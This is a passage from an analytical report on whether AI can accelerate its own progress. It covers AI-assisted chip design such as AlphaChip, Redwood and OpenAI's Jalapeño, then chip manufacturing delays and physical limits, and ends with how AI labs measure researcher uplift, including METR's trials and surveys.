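An AI agent that designs chips has fewer examples to learn from than one that writes ordinary software. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, identifies the main barrier as private designs and engineering experience, most of which never leave the companies that own them. OpenAI is working with Synopsys on specialised models, and some start-ups sell AI developers realistic chip-design tasks for training. Academic researchers often use open tools and ASAP7, a public model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers, so a design that works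 well in ASAP7 may do less well in a real process.

### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system for chip design, handles the part of placement that positions macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. A section of a chip can contain up to a few hundred macros and millions of logic gates. The positions of the macros affect the length of the wires everywhere else, and engineers could spend months adjusting them.

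Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described the system in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature in 2021. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then places the gates, and the system scores the layout on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. Through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, the network learns to choose positions that score better. It can train on earlier designs before it starts a new one, which the researchers call pre-training. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used it for its next TPU.

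Other researchers soon questioned whether reinforcement learning was better than older methods. Satrajit Chatterjee, then at Google, wrote a critical paper with Igor Markov and others, which Google declined to publish. They found that simulated annealing, a decades-old method, did better than reinforcement learning on older public circuits. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help and accepts some that don't, so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor layout.

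A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce Google's method in 2023. They used the code Google had released and rebuilt the parts it had left out. In most of their comparisons, simulated annealing, human experts or a commercial tool produced better layouts. Kahng had welcomed the original paper in a Nature commentary, which he later retracted. Markov, who by then worked at Synopsys, reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that Google's method was worse and slower than existing ones.

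Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the network, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. The test circuits also used older manufacturing technology than a TPU. After looking into the complaints, Nature published an addendum in September 2024 with more detail on the method. Google released a version of the network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

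The objection about pre-training is strong, because the original paper's main claim was that the system learns from experience. But before 2024 Google had not released a pre-trained network for outsiders to test. The San Diego group also noted that Google's documentation for the code had described results without pre-training as comparable to the paper's. The 2023 replication is therefore good evidence about the method when trained from scratch on modest hardware, but weak evidence about the version Google uses.

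Google has kept using AlphaChip. In 2024 it said it had used the tool on three generations of TPUs, though Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* puts the number at four. Google also said that AlphaChip's layouts for the newest of the three, Trillium, had wires about 6% shorter than those in its engineers' layouts, which doesn't mean the chip is 6% faster. Google's continued use suggests that AlphaChip doesn't make its chips worse, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats simulated annealing or the latest commercial tools, because Google's engineers can compare several layouts and pick the best.

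To settle the matter, researchers would need modern blocks that AlphaChip was not trained on. They would have the pre-trained network, simulated annealing, commercial tools and human experts each place the macros, and record the time and compute each one used. The same software would then finish all the layouts, and the researchers would publish each layout's final speed, power and area. TPU blocks are trade secrets, but Google could let an outside group run the comparison and publish only the totals.

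### Agents that write whole designs

AI models are now very good at short RTL problems. *Kolpona* (2026), a system of agents based on an open model with 27 billion parameters, solves 94.9% of the problems in VerilogEval v2, a popular benchmark. The model alone solves 73.1% on its first attempt. On the harder CVDP benchmark, Kolpona solves 46 of 78 problems, or 59%.

Agents can also write complete accelerators. In *AIChipBench* (2026), engineers built reference accelerators for several small language models and gave agents the interfaces and basic arithmetic components. For one of these models, Gemma 4 E4B, the agents' accepted designs added a median of 34,300 lines of code, compared with 31,884 lines in total for the engineers' design. The amount of code is no longer an obstacle, though a correct design isn't necessarily fast or small. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026),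 a survey, finds that tests on AI accelerators are still scarce and that it is largely unknown how well methods developed on other circuits work on them.

Krishna and colleagues used Design Conductor to design an accelerator based on TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for reducing the memory a language model needs. There was no public hardware implementation for the agents to copy. They worked from a request of about a page, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. In 80 hours they chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and placed and routed the design, which had 5,129 arithmetic units, for an FPGA. Five months earlier, the first version of Design Conductor had needed 12 hours and a very precise specification to build a much simpler processor.

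Krishna and colleagues estimate that the accelerator would occupy only 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process, while the largest AI chips measure about 800 square millimetres. They told the agents to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need, and they tested the complete system only in simulation. Verification and timing closure used the most AI computation, just as they use the most labour in a human team. People became the bottleneck because they couldn't review the design as fast as the agents produced it.

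Agents can also improve existing circuits. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reduced the energy per operation of a small matrix-multiplication circuit, laid out in ASAP7, by 77.7%. The starting design was an open-source circuit that nobody had optimised by hand, and as with kernels, such a weak baseline makes it hard to tell how an expert would have done. The operator also helped by correcting the scoring twice and restarting the search from the best earlier design.

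A few AI-assisted designs have reached tape-out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. In five weeks they went from empty code repositories to a chip design for a small neural network, with formal proofs, and submitted it to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share. Shuttles make it affordable to manufacture experimental chips, but the small designs they carry are far simpler than a large AI chip.

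### Redwood and EdgeALM

Redwood, an accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs, is the most ambitious published attempt to automate the whole process. Two architects wrote a high-level specification. According to Architect Labs's *Redwood* (2026), an AI system then produced the performance model, RTL, tests, formal proofs and kernels in less than two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. When the architects changed the specification, the system verified the new design and loaded it onto an FPGA within 48 hours. The FPGA version runs Llama and Qwen open language models.

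The tests reached 95% coverage in every block. Coverage is the share of a design's code, states or listed situations that the tests exercise, so 95% coverage doesn't mean the tests found 95% of the bugs. People also contributed more than the two architects' specification. Architect Labs has about 18 employees, who together have taped out more than 80 production chips, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. Their experience probably helped shape the AI system.

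Architect Labs calls Redwood "production-worthy", but it exists only on an FPGA, running at 250 megahertz. The company estimates that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process would run models 1.75 times as fast as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, on about half the power. Buntz (2026) points out in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that this compares a projection with a measured product. NVIDIA announced a faster successor in the same week and plans to sell it in the first half of 2027. Yang and colleagues, who built EdgeALM, add that Redwood's published evaluation covers only a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

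In EdgeALM, people did more of the design. They chose the instruction set and an architecture with separate engines for two kinds of arithmetic, and they planned how each engine would work. Agents then refined an initial version of the RTL. As the design filled up the FPGA, more and more of the agents' versions focused on timing closure. The final accelerator runs language and speech models with up to 13 billion parameters on 26 watts. It ran two models fast enough for real-time spoken conversation that NVIDIA's larger Jetson AGX Orin could not.

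EdgeALM uses 94% of the memory bandwidth that its design allows. Generating text one word at a time depends mainly on that bandwidth, so the agents have little left to gain unless someone redesigns the memory system. Yang and colleagues leave manufacturing the chip to future work. They call their process "recursive", but the accelerator that the agents improved did not help improve the agents.

The agents were quicker with the software. They produced a first working version in 36 minutes, and it generated 1.79 tokens a second. After 19.5 hours they had raised that speed sevenfold and reached the target people had set. Yang and colleagues think it helped that each of the chip's instructions covers a large piece of work, which lets an agent plan without writing long sequences of small steps. Hardware that is easier for AI to program would strengthen the link between the chip technology loop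 and the software loop.

### AI in OpenAI's and NVIDIA's own chips

The most direct evidence from manufactured silicon comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports OpenAI's claim that AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and of the vector units by 8%. The blocks also became faster and used less power than the initial versions. If these blocks took up half of the main die, the saving would be 4–5% of its area.

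That improvement is real but accounts for little of the chip's overall performance. In tests that Shan and colleagues watched in OpenAI's laboratory, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than any NVIDIA, AMD or Google chip they had tested. Much of that advantage comes from newer memory and an architecture that moves less data. Jalapeño produced about as much text per dollar as NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, but without a cost-saving software technique that Vera Rubin used.

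AI may have affected the architecture indirectly. Jalapeño's kernels are difficult to write, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI designed the hardware for the highest possible performance and relied on its coding agent, Codex, to find kernels that achieve it. A company without such agents might have chosen a slower chip that was easier to program.

OpenAI says its models helped it go from design to production in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the team's first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures may be right if OpenAI leaves out recruitment and early planning. Either is very fast for a new team, but OpenAI also spent heavily, hired excellent engineers and had Broadcom's help. Without a similar project that didn't use AI, we can't tell how many months AI saved.

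By August 2026 OpenAI had only engineering samples, and most production was scheduled for late 2027. In November, OpenAI reported that its models had also improved designs for RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set. It also said it was working with AMD on AMD's hardware.

NVIDIA said in 2022 that its H100 chip contained nearly 13,000 copies of arithmetic circuits designed by reinforcement learning. In its published example, an adder designed this way took up 25% less area than an equally fast one from a commercial design tool. Adders are a small part of a chip, but the H100 was mass-produced, and AI companies trained many models on it.

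In Burtsev's model, faster chip design shortens the delay in the feedback loop, while a chip that does more computation per dollar increases the loop's gain. In practice, faster design can also lead to better chips. Companies usually fix an AI chip's architecture years before mass production, while the models change within months. A shorter design period would let companies design for models closer to the ones the chip will run. Cheaper design could also make specialised chips worthwhile for smaller markets.

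### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and in December 2025 launched Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that aims to use AI to design chips and use those chips to train better AI. In its launch announcement, reproduced in *World-Renowned AI Chip Design Pioneers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini Secure $35M* (Nenni, 2025), the company promised a platform for every stage of the design process. By January 2026 it had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees, according to *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* (Peddie). The valuation reflects investors' expectations and the founders' reputation more than any results.

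Ricursive has since trained its own language model for the platform and released a general-purpose variant. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that this variant scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The company designed the model to suit the hardware that trains and runs it. This is useful experience for designing models and chips together, but the coding score doesn't show that the model can design a better chip.

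Access to data may be a bigger problem. Huxiu's overview warns that established chip companies may refuse to share data with start-ups that design their own chips, because they may see them as competitors. Companies that sell design agents to chip makers can learn from their customers' work, but they have to win those customers first.

### What would close the loop

A hardware loop is closed when AI makes a chip measurably better, developers train a model on that chip, and that model designs the next chip better than the previous model would have.

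| Chip | Did AI improve it? | Did it train a later model? | Did that model design a better chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Yes, by Google's own measurements; critics dispute the method's advantage | Yes | A Gemini-based system changed TPU circuits, with no published measure of the benefit |
| NVIDIA's H100 | Yes, in some arithmetic circuits | Yes | Not shown |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Yes, in at least two blocks | No; it is built to run models | Not shown |
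| Redwood | AI produced most of the design, so there is no earlier version to compare | No; it runs existing models | Qwen running on it helped with the next version |
| EdgeALM | Yes, agents refined a human design | No | Not shown |

Google has come closest to recursive improvement through chip design. AlphaChip helped lay out Trillium, and Google trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium chips. AlphaEvolve, using Gemini 2.0 models, then edited the design of a later TPU, though that edit probably made no difference to the chip. The circuit that Dean praised in 2026 may be a better example, but nobody has published a measurement of its benefit. Nor has anyone published a measurement of how much AlphaChip's layouts contributed to Gemini.

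Architect Labs presents Qwen's help with designing the next Redwood chip as an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Qwen would have given the same help if another chip had run it at the same speed, because Redwood was not used to train the model. Chips that only run models could still strengthen the self-improvement loop, since cheaper inference lets a company run more design agents for the same money.

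The third part is the hardest to show. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later AI system the same starting point and budget, then compare what each produces. For chips, both models would start from the same unfinished design, with the same tools and computing time. Otherwise the later model might do better only because it inherited a better design. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming to have made an AI system better at producing improvements had made such a comparison.

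Even a successful swap test wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the chip, because new models also benefit from better training methods and bigger budgets. If AI's changes to a chip gave a company 5% more training compute for the same money, the extra compute would add about a third of an ECI point, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. Engineers would have to repeat the chip design many times and verify every result to detect so small a difference between two models.

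## From chip design to working chips: delays, factories and physical limits

After engineers finish a design, each chip takes about four months to make, and a new factory takes years to build, so AI that designs chips faster shortens only part of the wait for better hardware. But chip research has produced such large gains in the past that a hardware loop may be more likely than a software loop to sustain acceleration, though with much longer delays.

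### From tape-out to a working data centre

After tape-out, the factory builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a round slice of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. For each layer, machines deposit material, project a pattern onto it with light and etch part of it away. The factory then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers.

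An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply the die with data. Packaging connects the memory to the die. In TSMC's CoWoS process, Epoch AI explains, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts.

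These times are for designs already in production. A new design takes longer, because engineers have to test the first chips and may need another batch. Most of the planned production of OpenAI's Jalapeño comes about two years after tape-out.

The chips then need servers, a building, cooling and power. In one fast example recorded by Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre grew from the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025. The table's times for installation and power are rougher than those for production because sites differ so much.

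| Step | Typical time | What more or faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic die | About 16 weeks before shipment | Waiting time between machines |
| Obtaining memory | At least 8 weeks before shipment, longer in a shortage | Forecasting and purchasing |
| Packaging and testing | About 8 weeks before shipment | Test programs and the diagnosis of faults |
| Installation | Months | Planning, and software for the new chips |
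| Power | Months with generators on site, often years for a new grid connection | Engineering studies and permit applications |
| A new chip factory, if existing ones are full | Years | Factory design and the scheduling of construction |

AI already shortens some delays, most clearly the time it takes to develop software for a new chip, as in Anthropic's move to AMD's chips. It can do much less to shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory's machines.

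Shortages also affect which design improvements are worth most. In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but about 12% of advanced logic production. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by late 2025, and logic dies 13–14%. If AI made every logic die 10% cheaper, the components would cost about 1.4% less, while a design that needed less memory could save much more.

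Companies can relieve such shortages without help from AI. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

### Experiments and unwritten skill

To find out whether a new manufacturing step works, engineers have to run real wafers through the machines and measure the results. Simulations help, but they can't predict every defect, and small errors add up. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and each step ruins 0.1% of the dies. Only 37% would work at the end. If each step ruined 0.01%, 90% would work. Engineers therefore have to find faults so rare that they are hard to detect in any one step.

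A trial of the whole process takes months, so engineers can run only a few in a row each year. They can test many variations at once or try a few steps separately, and AI could help them choose better variations. But adding researchers doesn't make a trial finish sooner, as in Trammell's example of the robot factory.

Chip researchers have also never written down much of what they know. Forethought points out that they often pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice. An experienced engineer might be able to tell from the pattern of defects on a wafer which machine is at fault, without being able to state a general rule. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, but they don't employ the engineers at TSMC or ASML. Data from the machines' sensors could replace some of this experience if the manufacturers agreed to share it.

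The delay also depends on the kind of research. Factories can often start making a new NVIDIA design straight away. If ASML improves its manufacturing machines, it has to build the new machines and chip makers have to install them before anyone gets a better chip. Discoveries in basic materials science can take much longer still to reach a factory.

### The returns to chip research

Moore's law is the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which seems to be strong evidence against a hardware feedback loop. But *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that each doubling of research inputs has recently produced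 about five doublings of computation per dollar, which seems to be evidence for one.

Both can be true because Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage improvement per researcher, which has fallen sharply, while the Forethought estimate compares doublings of chip performance with doublings of all the research done so far.

An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Bloom and colleagues' work, counts 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s, which made chips more than 30 million times as dense. Dividing 25 by 4.2 gives about six doublings of density for each doubling of research. When research grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total doubles as often as the yearly amount. The result is close to five, though the count of 25 is rough and density is not the same as computation per dollar.

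The second measure is the one that matters for a feedback loop. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computation per dollar. After five doublings, the same money pays for 32 times as many researchers. The next five doublings require only twice as much cumulative research, so they take less time, even though each researcher contributes a smaller percentage gain.

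The estimate of five covers all research inputs, including equipment and experiments. Davidson and colleagues assume that 60% of these inputs are human thinking, so the return to thinking alone is about three. They double this to six because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They lower it to about four because returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. Some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits. If so, the figure would be lower still.

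Any return above one implies acceleration, so a return of four leaves a wide margin. If the other adjustments are right, the return would stay above one unless thinking's share of research fell to 15%. It is less safe to assume that this share stays constant. If AI supplied a thousand times as much thinking but the number of test wafers stayed the same, experiments would probably limit progress. We can't use past returns to estimate how much progress thinking would bring in that case, because chip companies expanded their research staff and equipment together.

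### Forethought's estimates for the three loops

Forethought estimated how likely each feedback loop is to sustain acceleration by itself once AI has fully automated the work, and how much each could increase effective compute. An increase of 12 powers of ten would multiply effective compute by a trillion.

| Loop | Chance of sustaining acceleration | Main delay | Room for growth, in powers of ten |
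|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | About three months to train a new model | About 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 6 |
| Chip production | 80% | Years to build factories | About 5 with energy captured on Earth, 14 with all of the sun's energy |

The 50% figure for software comes from estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold. A doubling of research has produced roughly 1.4 doublings of efficiency in training image-recognition models, 0.8 in computer chess and 1.1 in linear programming, a type of optimization. After adjusting for gains in capability and for limited compute for experiments, Forethought estimates 1.2 doublings for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

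For chip production, the argument starts with robots that can build factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives a return of one, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above one. Scarce materials could lower it, though innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

The chance of acceleration rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration by itself would be 82.5% for two and 96.5% for three. But the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, both hardware loops would be weaker if extra compute added little to intelligence.

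These probabilities are informal judgements from what Davidson and colleagues describe as a rough research note. The probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. The 65% for chip technology suggests that Davidson and colleagues don't put much trust in their central estimate of four, which is far above the threshold.

### Physical limits

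The room for growth comes from separate calculations in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The software calculation starts with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take about 10^29 operations. If an operation is equally useful in both, training could become at least 100,000 times (five powers of ten) as efficient.

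Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten powers of ten, for a total of 9–15 and a midpoint of 12. Forethought's overview of the three loops gives 13 in its summary and 12 in its table, but this difference is small compared with the range. At the current rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, 12 powers of ten would take 30 years.

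The estimate for chip technology depends on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 and the chip resets it to 0. The cell no longer contains any trace of its earlier value. By the laws of thermodynamics, this loss of information must release at least a small amount of heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

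A simple operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought assumes a loss of 10 bits, to cover the intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for a good chip in 2025. That leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or about 6.5 powers of ten.

Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that only about two of those powers of ten are available within current chip technology. The rest would require kinds of chips that nobody can yet make. Landauer's limit would not apply, however, to a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards, because it would not have to erase anything. Nobody knows whether such reversible computing could be practical.

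Energy sets the limit on chip production. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold, so AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it did then. This figure is easier to check than the one for software, because we know how much sunlight reaches Earth. Some of this growth has already happened. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world uses roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so even 20 gigawatts would be more than 0.5% of the total.

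### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. They estimate that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs that growth has slowed further, but they may only reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's new Rubin chips begin.

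Most of this growth comes from higher spending. In the last quarter of 2023, companies spent about $15.5 billion on the AI chips for which Epoch AI has prices. Two years later, they spent about $60 billion in a quarter, after adjusting for inflation, a 3.9-fold increase. Each dollar also bought about 2.6 times as much performance, so the total computing power sold rose about tenfold in two years. (This is faster than 2.5-fold a year because it covers an earlier period and uses a slightly different measure of performance.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly finds that the growth in training compute relied mainly on building larger supercomputers, which now cost billions of dollars.

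A company can double its computing power by buying twice as many identical chips, but growth of this kind isn't evidence that AI is making hardware better, and it can't continue indefinitely. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and in June 2026 the five biggest spenders were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which has risen about 49% a year since 2023.

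Even that 49% is not evidence that AI has sped up chip development. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also an improvement of about 49% a year. Two chips can't establish a trend, but the comparison shows no sign that progress sped up once AI started to help.

Raw computing power may understate how much newer chips help with some kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure measures how much AI contributed to the chips' improvement.

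### Slow hardware and fast software

Acceleration may be slow because every improvement in hardware has to pass through factories. In Burtsev's model, long delays slow the amplification even when the feedback is strong. Better AI can plan experiments and write test programs, but it still has to wait for wafers, memory and power.

The stock of older chips adds relatively little delay when sales are growing rapidly. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60% of it at the end of that year was less than a year old. If every chip sold that year had been 10% faster, total capacity would have been about 6% higher by then. If sales levelled off, a better chip would take much longer to make up most of the stock.

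The main reply is that software gains need no new chips. A company can use a better training method on the chips it already has and train another model within months. Forethought expects software to drive most of the early progress, even if AI automated software and chip research at the same time. If so, slow factories would delay the hardware loops but not prevent an acceleration.

I find this reply convincing about the order of events but less so about how far software can go. Forethought itself estimates only an even chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration. The loop also needs compute for experiments, so a fixed stock of chips could slow software research too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress explodes but slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and further acceleration has to wait for hardware. In another, software improves a millionfold or more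 within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays.

Very capable AI might well build factories faster than people do, but hardly anyone has tried to work out how much faster. Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, as an example of how quickly physical systems can reproduce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats this kind of analogy as weak evidence. It identifies only one public study that makes explicit assumptions about AI and works through the engineering. In that study, Damon Binder designs a simple solar power system and finds that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system in weeks.

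Chip factories are much harder to copy than solar panels because they need extremely precise machines, which depend on many specialised suppliers. A similar study could take one existing chip factory, assume a number of AI workers and robots, and estimate how long each machine and its parts would take to make. The longest unavoidable sequence of steps would give a minimum delay for the chip production loop.

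## Measuring AI's contribution inside AI companies

AI companies publish many figures on how much their staff use AI, but few on how much it speeds up their research. Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that AI made a typical researcher at Anthropic two to three times as productive and sped up the company's research as a whole by less than that. Both estimates are rough because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI.

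### The missing comparison

To measure uplift, researchers need to know what the same people would have produced in the same months with the same chips but no AI. They can't observe this counterfactual, and a company's output from two years ago is a poor substitute because the company has since hired people, bought chips and changed its projects.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they now do with AI would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth because of AI, and it lies between the other two if people divide their time sensibly.

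Time savings can greatly overstate the value AI adds when it does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the value added is whatever the company gained from having fewer errors, rather than four years of someone's time. METR calls tasks like these "Cadillac tasks" if people do them only because AI has made them quick and they add much less value than the time savings suggest.

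### Why doubling coding speed does not double research output

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6 = 1.33, or 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8 = 1.5, or 50%.

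The uplift in value depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Cunningham (2025) gives a general formula:

output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × g^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here s is the share of time people used to spend on the tasks AI speeds up, g is the speed-up, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. In the example, s is 0.5 and g is 2. Output rises by 33% if code can't replace any other work (ε = 0), by 41% if ε is 1 (where the formula becomes g^s), and by 50% if ε is 2. Output doubles only if code can replace the other work completely.

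The gaps between the three measures grow as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's figures are gains of 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks. An honest report could therefore describe the same AI system as a 1.7-fold or a threefold improvement.

Research also needs chips. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that rule, if doubling the speed of coding lets each researcher produce 41% more, research would speed up by only 21% without more chips.

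### Five ways to estimate uplift

The table ranks the main methods by how directly they address the counterfactual.

| Method | Where the comparison without AI comes from | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which tasks or people go without AI | Too low if the keenest AI users stay away |
| Staff survey | People estimate what they would have produced | Usually too high |
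| Task logs | A person or an AI model estimates how long the same work would take by hand | Too high, because without AI people would do different work |
| Code counts | The company's own output before AI | Too high if the new code is longer or less useful |
| Spending shares | None | Could go either way |

A trial with serious flaws can still be less informative than a careful survey, as METR found when it repeated its best-known experiment.

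### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source software. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. There were 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

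That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much. It still shows that self-reports can be unreliable, though Kwa thinks part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, with estimates ranging from 5% to 25% across tasks and developers.

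METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

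Developers who ran several agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and an effect would be harder to detect.

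The feedback loop depends on how much researchers gain from a more capable model, and Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures this. A company could run one by giving some staff its newest model and others the previous one. This would be more useful for studying the loop than comparing work with and without AI, and it should be easier to recruit for because nobody would have to work without AI.

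### What staff believe

The best-known survey from inside an AI company is Anthropic's March 2026 poll, in which the median estimate was that AI multiplied output by four. METR (2026) got lower estimates when it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question, and their speed by 3.

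Part of the gap between the two surveys may be real, because Anthropic's staff had early access to Mythos Preview and know how to use it. The wording probably matters as well. Anthropic asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which is close to uplift on old tasks and, taken literally, should give a low estimate. METR suspects that respondents instead think of the work they now do with AI, which gives a high estimate.

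METR tried to make people think about value by asking, for example, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The seven people with the most extreme answers each gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so respondents may have unusual views or experience.

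The trend in these estimates may be more reliable than their level. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, reported a twofold gain in March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. If people exaggerate by about the same proportion each year, AI's contribution still grew by roughly half from 2025 to 2026. However, people who expect AI to keep improving may remember a steeper rise than occurred.

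METR advises AI companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to survey managers or staff who study productivity. These people have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost, and they have less reason to judge AI by how pleasant it is to use.

### Records of completed work

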